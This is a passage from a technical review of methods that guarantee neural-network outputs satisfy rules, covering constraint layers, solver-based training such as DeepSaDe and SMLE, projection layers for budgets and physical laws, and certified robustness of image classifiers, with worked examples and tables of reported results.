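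| Penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | 17.27 | none |

The combined version removed every violation and gained 1.03 points on the lenient measure and 1.29 on the strict one. Nearly all of that gain came from the penalty. Only the repair guarantees that the labels satisfy the rules, and it added 0.03 and 0.01 points to what the penalty had gained.

The other models show a similar range. The best of the nine constrained versions beat ordinary training by 0.19 to 1.38 points on the lenient measure and by 0.05 to 1.44 on the strict one. These are the best results over several penalty weights and repair thresholds, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Every version of RCLSTM with a penalty did worse than ordinary training on the strict measure.

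The guarantee also depends on the threshold. The repair moves a score only 0.001 past it, so a label that the solver switches on at a threshold of 0.5 gets a score of 0.501. If a user later raises the threshold to 0.6, that label is dropped and the prediction may break a rule again.

Repair can also hide useful information. When a network gives high scores to both "red" and "green", the contradiction is a sign that something has gone wrong. After the repair, the program that plans the car's route receives one colour, possibly the wrong one, and no warning. Engineers could keep the warning by recording which labels the solver changed. These changes are easy to list, but the record wouldn't explain why the network scored the labels as it did.

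Later work on ROAD-R suggests that the rules help accuracy most when labels are scarce. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) introduces a way to compute the penalty with far less memory. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, it handled all 243 rules, while the standard method could handle at most 40. With all the labelled data, the penalty changed RCGRU's baseline lenient f-mAP of 33.39 by between −1.23 and +1.03 points, depending on the logic. With only 20 percent of the labelled data, Gödel logic raised the score from 26.81 to 30.76.

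They also applied the penalty to unlabelled video, where a network can still learn from the rules. With 10 percent of the data labelled and another 10 percent unlabelled, the best result was 27.24, compared with 24.49 for ordinary training on the labelled part alone. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little in these experiments, because the baseline was slightly better with 75 percent of the labels than with all of them.

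### Layers that cannot break a rule

A solver that runs after training doesn't affect what the network learns. A constraint layer makes the correction inside the network, using operations that have gradients, so training can adjust the weights with the correction in place.

The simplest such layer enforces rules of the form "A implies B" by setting B's score to the higher of A's and B's raw scores. In the fish example from the first section, A is "shark" and B is "fish". If their raw scores are 0.8 and 0.3, both final scores are 0.8. B's final score can never be lower than A's, so the rule holds at every threshold.

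If the picture shows a shark, the layer has filled in a missing label, but if it shows an umbrella, the layer has added a second false label. Lowering "shark" to 0.3 would also satisfy the rule, and would be correct only for the umbrella. The rule alone doesn't determine which of the two scores is wrong.

The layer also creates a problem for training. In a picture of a trout, "fish" is correct and "shark" is wrong. The final score for "fish" is 0.8, but it comes from "shark", so an ordinary loss would partly reward the network for a high "shark" score and would give the raw "fish" score no gradient. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, who used this layer in their 2020 network C-HMCNN, changed the loss so that when "fish" is correct, it takes the maximum only over labels that are also correct.

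Most of ROAD-R's rules forbid pairs of labels, and taking a maximum cannot enforce these rules. *CCN+* (2024), by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, extends the approach to any rule in propositional logic. In outline, its layer processes the labels in a fixed order. The rules and the earlier scores determine a permitted interval for each label, and the layer moves any raw score outside its interval to the nearest end.

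Suppose "red" comes before "green" and the threshold is 0.5. A layer can enforce "not both" by capping the score for "green" at 1 minus the score for "red". If the raw scores are 0.6 for "red" and 0.95 for "green", the layer lowers "green" to 0.4 and the model reports a red light, even though "green" had a much higher raw score. With the opposite order, the layer would lower "red" to 0.05 and the model would report a green light. Both results satisfy the rule, but which light the model reports depends on the order of the labels.

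Moving scores to the end of an interval can distort results in another way. In *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, Upreti and Belle (2026) studied a similar layer in networks that generate artificial numerical data. For some rules, the layer pushed nearly every sample to the edge of the permitted range, so the data satisfied the rules but were unrealistic.

Processing labels one at a time can also leave a later label with no valid value. For example, if the rules are "A implies B" and "A implies not B" and the layer switches A on first, no value of B satisfies both. The layer therefore needs a third rule, "not A", which follows from the other two.

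*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) derives such rules automatically before training. It starts with the last variable and works backwards, adding whatever rules the earlier variables need to avoid dead ends. The finished layer then goes through the variables from first to last and, for each, picks the highest-scoring value that the rules still permit. Deriving the rules can take a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of earlier variables that the rules tie to a single variable.

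*PiShield* (2024) is a software package that adds these layers to networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, so designers don't have to program them themselves. Users can switch the layers on during training, during use, or both.

### Choosing among whole answers

Two other designs treat the answer as a whole. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, rewrite the rules as a list of alternatives and give the network a separate output formula for each one. Their example is a number x that must satisfy x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2. Write r for the raw output and g for a function that never returns a negative number, such as the ReLU. The two formulas are

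x = g(r) + 2 and x = −g(−r) − 2.

With the ReLU and a raw output of 1, the first formula gives 3 and the second gives −2. Both formulas give valid results for any raw output, and the network learns which one to use during training. The difficulty is that the list of alternatives can be very long. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) puts their number in the trillions for the task of finding a path across a 12-by-12 map.

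Their own layer gives a probability to each complete combination of labels y for an input x:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the combination before the rules apply, and c is 1 if the combination is admissible and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

In the traffic-light example for semantic loss, where exactly one colour must be on, red alone has probability 0.32 and green alone 0.12, so Z is 0.44. The layer gives red alone 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and green alone about 0.27. "Both" and "neither" get zero, so the model can never output them. Semantic loss uses the same 0.44, but only to compute a penalty during training.

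This layer compares complete answers, so an early choice cannot force a bad later one, as it can in a layer that works through the labels in order. It can also represent labels that tend to occur together, by making q a mixture of distributions that each treat the labels as independent.

Computing Z is the hard part. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into one circuit, as Xu and colleagues did for semantic loss, and q into another. Computing Z then takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. Even so, the circuit for paths on the 12-by-12 map had a size of about 10¹⁰.

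### How much accuracy the layers add

On ROAD-R, repair alone removed all violations and left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rises much more on tasks where the whole output has to be right. Ahmed and colleagues tested their layer on the grid paths and sushi rankings that Xu and colleagues had used, and on maps from the video game *Warcraft II*, where the network sees a picture of the terrain and has to mark the cheapest route between two corners. Konathala and colleagues used maps of the same kind, in two sizes. All figures are percentages, and with a layer every output was valid:

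| Task | Layer | Valid without layer | Correct without layer | Correct with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in 4-by-4 grid | Semantic probabilistic | 7.0 | 5.6 | 37.6 |
| Ranking of four kinds of sushi | Semantic probabilistic | 2.7 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| Route on 12-by-12 map | Semantic probabilistic | 56.9 | 55.0 | 78.2 |
| Route on 12-by-12 map | CCN+ | 62.5 | 59.7 | 74.2 |
| Route on 12-by-12 map | CASPER | 62.5 | 59.7 | 78.7 |
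| Route on 30-by-30 map | CASPER | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.1 |

The difference from ROAD-R comes partly from the metric. A route with one gap counts as wrong even if 143 of its 144 squares are right, so the share of correct routes can never exceed the share of valid ones. Without a layer, nearly all the valid routes on the smaller map were also correct, so invalid output was the main source of error. Under f-mAP, by contrast, a box with one wrong label still gets credit for its correct labels. When Ahmed and colleagues scored individual squares on the 12-by-12 map, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent without the layer to 96.3 percent with it.

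Validity also helps less as the task grows. Konathala and colleagues added CASPER to a network they had trained without it. About half of the previously invalid routes became optimal on the smaller map, but only about one in fifteen did on the larger one. Every route on the larger map now reached its goal, but roughly seven in eight were not optimal.

They also trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer. On the smaller map, 60.5 percent of its routes were valid, slightly fewer than for a network trained without it. Training with the layer did not make the network follow the rules without it, so anyone who removes the layer, for example to save time, loses the guarantee.

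The older layers can be too slow to use. Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. CCN+ stayed within this limit on the smaller map but not on the larger one, and the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded it on both, despite its good results in the earlier study. CASPER stayed within the limit on both maps, but it was not always the most accurate method. When adding two handwritten 100-digit numbers, it got 13.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 28.0 percent for a method that does not guarantee valid outputs.

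Two layers that both guarantee the rules are satisfied can still differ in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with C-HMCNN on 12 datasets with hierarchies of labels, mostly from genetics. Their layer predicted the complete set of labels correctly more often on 11 of them, by 0.7 to 10.5 percentage points. The two were about equal on the twelfth.

The most controlled comparison is *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, November 2026), which generated artificial tasks with random rules and varied the number of rules per label. An ordinary network broke the rules in about 10 percent of predictions with two rules per label and about 4 percent with four. Adding CCN+ raised the share of completely correct predictions by 1.0 point with two rules per label and lowered it by 1.6 points with four, with standard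 errors of about one point. It also reduced accuracy by 1.3 points with two rules per label and 16,000 training examples.

A solver that changed as few labels as possible did better, with gains of 3.9 and 1.6 points. The same kind of repair lowered accuracy on ROAD-R, but the measure here is different because it counts only complete answers. The artificial data may also favour the solver. Buleshnyi and colleagues generate data in two ways, one of which replaces a network's output with the nearest admissible one, as the solver does with a prediction.

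The most accurate model in their comparison was not given the rules. It predicts the labels one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, so it can learn from examples which labels go together. With two rules per label, it gained 7.5 points over the ordinary network, and its violations fell to 1.1 percent. With four, it gained 3.1 points and had no violations. Buleshnyi and colleagues point out that this model still doesn't guarantee that the rules are satisfied, and they propose adding a solver to repair any remaining violations.

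## Household budgets and other numerical limits

The layers in the previous section mostly choose among combinations of labels. A rule about numbers, such as "a household's expenses must not exceed its income", allows infinitely many predictions, and a prediction can break it by any amount. One way to guarantee that predictions satisfy such a rule is to use a solver during training to find weights with which the network cannot break it. The other is to let the network predict freely and then move each prediction to the nearest one that satisfies the rule.

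Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) took the first route in *DeepSaDe*. In their main task, a network predicts five kinds of household expense from 13 facts about the household, including its income. The predictions must not total more than the income, and predicted spending on going out must not exceed 5 percent of it.

### Weights that obey the rule for every household

The earlier layers of a network turn its inputs into features, and the last layer only multiplies these features by weights and adds them up. An SMT solver can handle a single layer this simple during training, but not a whole network. DeepSaDe therefore uses a solver to set the last layer's weights and gradient descent to set all the others.

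Suppose the last layer predicts total spending S from the income I and one feature h:

S = w × h + 0.5 × I

Incomes in the training data run from 20 to 100, and interval bounds show that h stays between 0 and 10. The rule S ≤ I then requires w × h ≤ 0.5 × I. This is hardest to satisfy when the feature is largest and the income smallest, at h = 10 and I = 20, which gives w ≤ 1. This single condition on the weight ensures that the rule holds for every household in these ranges.

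The last layer can use I because DeepSaDe copies every input that appears in a rule straight to that layer through a skip connection. Without this copy, the solver could rely only on income being at least 20, so it would have to keep S at or below 20 for every household.

The interval bounds make the rule stricter than necessary because they ignore any link between h and I. Perhaps no household with an income of 20 ever has a feature value of 10, but the solver has to allow for one, and the resulting limit on w keeps predictions low for rich households too.

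Training starts from weights that satisfy the rules and works through the data five households at a time. For each batch, the program computes the usual gradients. It first tries moving the last layer's weights along their gradient, which takes the least computation, and checks a few points from the farthest to the nearest until one satisfies the rules. If none does, the solver searches a small box next to the current weights for values that satisfy the rules and bring as many predicted expenses as possible within a set distance of the recorded ones. If no weights in the box satisfy the rules, the program flips the signs of some gradients at random and searches in another direction.

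Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which can undo the guarantee. If the update lets h reach 12, a network with a weight of 1 predicts that a household with an income of 20 will spend 22. DeepSaDe therefore evaluates the network just before this update, while the rules still provably hold, and returns the version that did best on separate validation data.

The small steps come from an earlier method for linear models, which have only one layer. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) first gave the solver the entire learning problem at once, but the solver became too slow beyond a few dozen training examples.

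### What the guaranteed budget cost

Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with a network trained with a penalty for violations, choosing the penalty's weight to minimize violations. The penalty network's predictions satisfied both rules on 93.5 percent of instances. They then used the verifier Marabou to search for counterexamples near each household, changing each input by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marabou found a counterexample near 97 percent of the households. These cases are plausible, since the average distance between two households on the same scale is 0.75.

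DeepSaDe had no violations and no counterexamples. Its mean squared error was 38.36, compared with 30.50 for the penalty network. Its training took 102,341 seconds (about 28 hours), compared with under four minutes for the penalty network.

When measuring error, the researchers left out the 35,317 of 41,417 household records that break at least one of the two rules, because a model that obeys the rules cannot match them. Such a model would be wrong about most of this dataset if it were used to forecast what households really spend. The rules make more sense if the output is a budget that a household should keep to.

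Goyal and colleagues chose such data deliberately. A bank's past decisions may contain a bias that a new model should not copy, and nobody can simply correct the records in advance. If a household's expenses exceed its income, for example, it is unclear which expenses to reduce and by how much. Two of the other four tasks also use data that break the rules. In one, the model decides on loans and must refuse any applicant with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history. In the other, it assigns songs to genres and must classify a Beatles song as rock or pop.

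| Task and measure | DeepSaDe | Alternative | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses, squared error | 38.36 | 30.50 (penalty) | 102,341 and 227 |
| Loans, accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% (semantic loss) | 447 and 45 |
| Music genres, accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% (semantic loss) | 6,580 and 101 |
| Handwritten digits, all correct | 6.6% | 23.9% (no rule) | 227,928 and 3,215 |
| Sushi ranking, all correct | 11.1% | 4.1% (semantic loss) | 17,586 and 298 |

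The differences in accuracy on loans and music are not statistically significant. A penalty was nearly enough for the loan rule, leaving counterexamples near only 0.2 percent of applicants. The network trained with semantic loss obeyed the Beatles rule on 99.97 percent of songs in tests, but Marabou found counterexamples near 42 percent of them.

In the digit task, the network is given four handwritten digits and must report which ones appear, and the reported digits must add up to more than 10. An ordinary network satisfied this rule 88 percent of the time and got all the digits right more than three times as often as DeepSaDe. The interval bounds may explain part of DeepSaDe's lower accuracy. The solver has to satisfy the rule for every combination of features within the bounds, which the paper describes as very wide, and many of those combinations probably don't correspond to any picture.

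DeepSaDe did best on the sushi task, where the network is given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicts the order of four more. The ordinary network almost never produced a valid ranking, so it was almost never completely right. But it got 75.7 percent of the individual entries right, compared with 67.2 percent for DeepSaDe. Semantic loss also gave a valid ranking every time in the tests, but only when the penalty was so heavy that accuracy hardly counted in training.

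A guarantee does not always raise the error. With linear models and a smaller dataset of 1,000 households, Goyal and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 192 with SaDe and 243 with a penalty, though both figures varied by about 100 between runs. Training took 3,297 seconds with SaDe and 123 seconds with the penalty.

### A cheaper proof through clipping

Much of DeepSaDe's computation goes into repeatedly solving for weights under bounds that keep changing. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) builds the bounds into the network. It adds a step that clips each feature to a lower and an upper limit, and trains these limits along with the weights. If the limits for a feature h are 0 and 10, any value above 10 becomes 10, whatever the earlier layers compute.

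A proof can then ignore the earlier layers, however large they are, and use only the last layer and the limits, which can be constants or simple functions of the input. After each training step, a solver looks for features within the limits that would break the rule, and the program changes the last layer's weights as little as possible to remove the violation. When the solver can find no more counterexamples, the rule holds. Like DeepSaDe, the method is cautious because it also removes counterexamples that the earlier layers would never produce.

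Francobaldi and Lombardi tested this on artificial data, on forecasts for 25 time series, and on five datasets in which some labels exclude each other. The program can fail, because it gives up after a set number of rounds of search and repair, but every model in the study ended with a guarantee. These models were usually about as accurate as a network whose outputs a solver repairs afterwards. On the most demanding label rules, the solver's repairs made prediction up to 8,192 times slower than with an ordinary network, while the clipped network took about twice as long as an ordinary one. Francobaldi and Lombardi also trained networks as usual on corrected data, and in the worst cases these broke the rules on more than half of the test examples.

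One of the forecasting rules is another example of a guaranteed rule that can be false. It forbids consecutive predictions from differing by more than the 90th percentile of jumps in the series. About one real jump in ten exceeds that limit, so the model can never predict a jump that large. The proofs also don't cover rounding errors in the deployed network, which are left to future work.

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, extended the method to rules that compare two inputs. For example, if two people differ only in race, their predicted risk of reoffending may differ by at most a set amount. The original training algorithm failed on such rules, so they designed a new one. All the models they report satisfy their rules over the whole input range. On three datasets about reoffending, law school admission and crime rates, the models were more accurate than those trained with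 a method built specifically for this kind of fairness, which gives no guarantee for individual inputs. The fairness rule does not cover two people who differ in both race and neighbourhood.

According to Francobaldi and colleagues, DeepSaDe and SMLE were the only earlier methods that combined guarantees with a wide choice of rules. Supporting such a wide choice can reduce accuracy. In a test of recognising a handwritten zero despite small changes to the pixels, their network was provably right on 90.6 percent of images at the largest change tested, compared with 99.0 percent for a specialised method.

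### Moving a prediction to the nearest admissible point

A simpler approach adjusts the network's predictions without changing its weights. Suppose a network predicts expenses of 30, 40 and 50 for a household with an income of 100. The total exceeds the income by 20. Subtracting a third of the excess from each expense gives about 23.3, 33.3 and 43.3 and brings the total down to 100. This step, called a projection, finds the prediction closest to the original in straight-line distance that keeps expenses within income.

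The same calculation works for any single linear inequality. Write y for the list of predictions, a for the list of their coefficients in the rule, and b for the limit, so that the rule is a·y ≤ b. Here a·y means the sum of the products of matching entries. The corrected prediction is

y′ = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / (a·a).

In the example, a is (1, 1, 1), a·y is 120, b is 100 and a·a is 3, so the formula subtracts 20/3 from each expense. If the prediction already satisfies the rule, the maximum is zero and the prediction doesn't change. The formula has gradients, so designers can use it as a constraint layer.

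The projection enforces the rule without using any information about how households spend. It cuts rent and going out by the same amount, even if the network always predicts rent correctly. It also places every corrected prediction exactly on the limit, so each household whose predicted expenses it reduces will appear to spend its whole income. Upreti and Belle found similar clustering at the limit in artificial data.

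Goyal and colleagues left repairs of this kind out of the DeepSaDe comparison, arguing that they do not work for rules in general. The SaDe paper uses the budget as its example. If a network predicts 8 for going out and 112 for everything else, reducing both in proportion brings the total down to 100 but leaves 6.7 for going out, which is still above the 5 percent limit. This objection applies to scaling, but a projection can take both rules into account together. These studies do not show whether a projection layer would match DeepSaDe's accuracy on the budget task in much less time.

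### Many limits at once

Projecting predictions onto one rule can break another. For predictions of 2, 40 and 78, the formula subtracts 6.7 from each and makes the first expense negative. To keep every expense at or above zero, the designer needs three more rules, which makes four rules for three outputs. HardNet, a layer proposed earlier, can enforce several linear rules with one formula, but only if the rules are linearly independent, which four rules on three outputs cannot be.

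*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its layer goes through all 14 groups of up to three of the four rules. For each group, it computes the point nearest the original predictions that meets those limits exactly. It discards the points that break another rule and returns the nearest one left. In the example, that point comes from the group "the total is 100 and the first expense is 0", and the corrected expenses are 0, 31 and 69. A second network can shift each point along the boundary when this improves the result.

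The guarantee holds for every input if the rules are linear in the outputs and at least one output satisfies them all. But the method may have to check up to 2ᵐ − 1 groups for m rules. A reduced version checks fewer and took about 45 percent less time in one experiment.

In that experiment, networks learned to choose five numbers that minimize a given formula subject to five inequalities and three equations. CAffNet satisfied every constraint and reached an average value of −0.343, close to a conventional solver's −0.349, while a network trained with a penalty reached −0.176. For 1,000 test cases, the conventional solver took 25.7 seconds, CAffNet 1.3 seconds and the penalty network about a thousandth of a second. A second version of CAffNet, using a transformer instead of a simple network, also satisfied every constraint but reached only −0.158, so the layer alone doesn't ensure a good answer.

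Zhao and colleagues also simulated a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal past three obstacles. The networks using a penalty or HardNet broke 2.6 percent of the rules, and the robot hit obstacles. With CAffNet, the network broke no rules and the robot arrived near the goal, but the average score, which combines distance from the goal with steering effort (lower is better), was about twice as high. The comparison may favour the unsafe networks, because a path through an obstacle can be shorter than a path around it.

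When the projection was added to a network trained without it, the robot avoided the obstacles but got stuck near one of them and never reached the goal. The projection can prevent a collision at each moment, but it doesn't find a way around the obstacle. The network has to learn to do that by training with the projection in place.

### Conservation laws

Conservation laws are numerical rules that use "equals" instead of "at most". When a network replaces part of a climate model, for example, the water that leaves one place must appear in another. Small losses add up because the simulation uses each output as its next input. If it lost 0.01 percent of its water at every half-hour step and none was replaced, about 63 percent would be gone after 10,000 steps, or roughly seven months.

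The projection formula enforces such a law if the designer removes the maximum, so that it corrects shortfalls as well as excesses. Suppose there are 100 units of water and a network predicts 90 as vapour, 3.9 as cloud and 0.1 as rain. Six units are missing, so the formula adds 2 to each quantity and gives 92, 5.9 and 2.1. The total is now exact, but the predicted rain is 21 times what it was. A designer can weight the correction so that larger quantities absorb more of it. The law fixes only the total, so the accuracy of the parts still depends on the network and on how the correction is weighted.

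Penalties work poorly for equations. In the experiment with five inequalities and three equations, the penalty network satisfied every inequality in the tests but violated every equation, by 0.016 on average. A network can usually satisfy an inequality with room to spare, but an equation requires an exact value, and training by small steps brings the network close to that value without reaching it.

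Zhao and colleagues list several methods that always satisfy equations. One is ACnet, which Beucler and colleagues published in 2021 for networks that emulate physical systems. It rewrites nonlinear conservation laws as linear ones. This suggests that a hard constraint is the natural choice for a law that must hold exactly, at least when the law can be rewritten this way.

### Curved limits

Some physical rules cannot easily be written in linear form. For example, a robot's change of position depends on the cosine of its direction, and an obstacle may be an ellipse. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules by approximation. Its layer replaces each curved limit with a straight one that has the same slope at the current prediction, moves the prediction towards the straight limit, and repeats the process from the new point.

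Suppose a network with a single output y first predicts 3, but the rule requires y² ≤ 1. The square exceeds the limit by 8, and the slope of y² at 3 is 6, so the first correction step subtracts 8/6 and gives 1.67. Further steps give 1.13, 1.008 and 1.00003. The values approach 1 very quickly, but none of them satisfies the rule. The actual method adds a damping term, which shortens the steps and keeps the correction from getting stuck between several limits.

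Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so enough steps bring it below any chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that an admissible output exists, the rules are smooth, the damping is strong enough, and the slopes are never zero while a rule is still broken. Even then, a network that stops after a fixed number of steps can produce an output slightly outside the limits, so only the rule with a tolerance added meets the strict definition of a hard constraint.

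They tested the method on a simulated robot that plans ten moves ahead around an elliptical obstacle. Each plan has 50 numbers and has to satisfy 30 equations of motion and 50 inequalities. The comparison includes DC3, an earlier method that satisfies the equations and then reduces the other violations step by step. The first column of figures shows how much worse the plans were than those of a conventional solver, averaged over 100 starting positions:

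| Method | Average excess cost | Largest error in the equations of motion | Largest violation of the obstacle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.045 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.066 |
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.006 |

HardNet++ produced by far the best plans and came closest to respecting the obstacle limit of 1. But its worst error in the equations of motion means that a planned position can differ slightly from where the robot would really go. DC3 had no such error, but its plans were about ten times further from the best possible objective value. An engineer can allow for the remaining obstacle violations by making the obstacle a little larger in the rule than it is in reality, but a similar margin wouldn't work for the equations of motion, because an error in either direction violates them.

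The layer made 500 corrections for each prediction. Goertzen and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear how much of the speed advantage over a conventional solver remains.

### Either one range or the other

A rule containing "or" creates a different difficulty because it can leave gaps between allowed values. Suppose a pump has to run at a level between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, because levels between 3 and 7 damage it. If the network predicts 4.5, the nearest allowed level is 3. That is easy to find, but with many rules and outputs the allowed region breaks into many separate pieces, and standard solvers for linear problems need a region without gaps.

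*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) fills the gaps between admissible levels without changing the answer. Filling in the whole range from 0 to 10 would make the prediction of 4.5 admissible, so the layer first pairs each admissible level with its distance from the prediction, which is 1.5 for level 3 and 2.5 for level 7. It then fills the gaps with mixtures of these pairs. Level 5, halfway between 3 and 7, is assigned the average distance of 2, although its real distance from 4.5 is only 0.5. The solver minimises the assigned distance, so it returns 3.

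The method can fail if two levels tie. For a prediction of 5, levels 3 and 7 are both at a distance of 2, and so is every mixture of them. A solver might then return 5, which is in the forbidden gap. Pal and Li's guarantee therefore requires a solver that always returns a corner of the filled-in region, as some standard ones do. It also requires the layer to combine every option in each active rule with every option in the others, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

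The first test was an artificial task of setting fans, chillers and pumps in a cooling system under seven either-or rules. The full method satisfied the rules in every case and had lower error than ordinary training or penalties, especially on inputs unlike the training data. This test favours methods that are given the rules, because the correct answers came from a program that follows them. Each prediction took 28.6 milliseconds, compared with less than a thousandth of a millisecond for a network without the layer.

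The second test used real data on blood cells. The rules required that if certain genes are active in a cell, at least one of the matching cell types receives a high enough probability. They improved accuracy when there were few labelled cells, but with more data the network without rules became the most accurate. For some cells the rules contradict each other, and the layer then leaves the prediction unchanged. The reported satisfaction of 100 percent excludes those cells, so someone using such a model would need to know when the rules conflict and the guarantee does not apply.

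*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) gives a different solution for controllers. A second network estimates which of the separate admissible regions is nearest, and the layer projects the output onto that one. If the estimate is wrong, the output moves further than necessary but is still admissible. The method assumes that at least one region is never empty.

### Where the guarantee ends

DeepSaDe takes the range of each input from the smallest and largest values in the training data. In the example with incomes from 20 to 100, the rule allowed a weight of at most 1. With that weight, a household with an income of 15 and a feature value of 10 would have a predicted spending of 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, which is more than it earns. The proof is still correct because it covers only incomes from 20 to 100, but the network makes this prediction without any warning.

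Engineers can reject inputs outside the range or choose a wider range before training. A wider range tightens the limit on the weight, which leaves the predictions for all households less room to vary. If the range started at an income of 10, for example, the weight could be at most 0.5. Engineers using SMLE face the same choice because it also assumes a bounded range.

An exact projection does not depend on such a range, because it uses each household's actual income. It works for an income of 15 or 15,000, as long as an admissible prediction exists. If a self-employed person reports an income of −5 after a bad year, none exists, because expenses that are each at least zero cannot add up to −5 or less. The designer then has to decide what the model should do.

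All these methods also use their input numbers without checking them. If someone types an income of 1,000 instead of 100, a model can recommend spending 900 and still satisfy the rule. The robot's rules keep it away from obstacles only if the equations describe its movement correctly. Zhao and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not show that the rules are complete or the model of the system is accurate.

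Finally, the rule has to refer to quantities that the model receives or outputs as numbers. A household's income is one, but the presence of a pedestrian in a camera image is not, for the reason given in the first section. Goyal and colleagues leave rules about things like pedestrians to future research. A rule about the pixels themselves, such as a limit on how much each may change, avoids this problem.

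## A digit classifier with certified robustness

The most widely studied guarantee for image classifiers uses a rule of this kind, which requires that no change to an image within a radius ε alters the predicted class. Usually, ε limits the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A certificate is a proof that the rule holds around one particular image.

The penalties described earlier lower the loss at altered images that an attack finds. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss for every altered image within the radius, which makes the trained network easier to certify.

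### From interval bounds to a loss

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Interval bounds give a lower and an upper limit on each score for all images within the radius. The worst-case gap between the correct class and a wrong class is the correct class's lower limit minus the wrong class's upper limit. If this gap is positive for every wrong class, the image has a certificate.

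Suppose a network gives a picture of a 3 the scores 2.5 for "3", 1.5 for "5" and −0.5 for "8", so it classifies the picture correctly. For all images within the radius, these scores lie within [2, 3], [0.5, 2.5] and [−1, 0]. The worst-case gap is 2 − 0 = 2 against "8" and 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 against "5". The bounds therefore rule out "8" but not "5". Misclassifying an image within the radius as "5" may still be impossible, because the lowest score for "3" and the highest for "5" may belong to different images.

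The usual loss for a classifier is

ln(1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over all wrong classes).

Ordinary training calculates the loss from the gaps for the unaltered picture, 1 and 3, which give 0.35. Certified training uses the worst-case gaps instead, which give 1.02. To lower that loss, training has to raise the worst-case gap against "5", and once that gap is above zero, the picture is certified. The calculated gap is never larger than the true smallest gap, so the calculated loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

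At the full radius, the bounds of an untrained network are so wide that training is unstable. Training therefore usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually.

### Why loose bounds train better

Networks trained on interval bounds usually end up with more certificates than networks trained on the much tighter bounds that verifiers often use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise and discontinuous, so a small change to the weights can make it jump. The other is that training on interval bounds changes the network until those bounds become fairly tight, whereas training on other bounds does not.

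The small network from the first section, which adds x and −x and always outputs 0, illustrates the second explanation. Training on interval bounds penalises the excess width of the network's bounds, so it favours weights that don't rely on large terms cancelling out. This probably also rules out some useful computations, which would help explain why certified networks are less accurate on unaltered images.

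The best current methods therefore give interval bounds only a small role. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the loss

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack).

Another, SABR, computes interval bounds for only a small box of images around one that an attack has found. Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. To get a proof, researchers run a verifier on the trained network, often for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

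Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network on attacked images. It then trains a student network of the same design to give the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. The loss combines this with interval bounds, again weighted by α. When the researchers lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy on unaltered images rose, while the number of certificates rose at first and then fell sharply.

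One student was easier to verify than its teacher but less accurate. On small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67 percent of images correctly and 72.41 percent withstood a strong set of attacks, but the verifier could not prove the rule for any of the first ten images. The student classified 79.21 percent correctly and 68.39 percent withstood the attacks, and the verifier proved the rule for 65.08 percent.

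### What the best networks achieve

Researchers report two figures for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate.

The main tests use CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps.

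The table shows results from 2026, with standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, obtained the first three rows by retuning older methods. CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also uses a teacher, but its student learns to match the teacher's intermediate features instead of its outputs. All figures are percentages:

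| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, retuned | 71.4 / 55.5 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0 / 64.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
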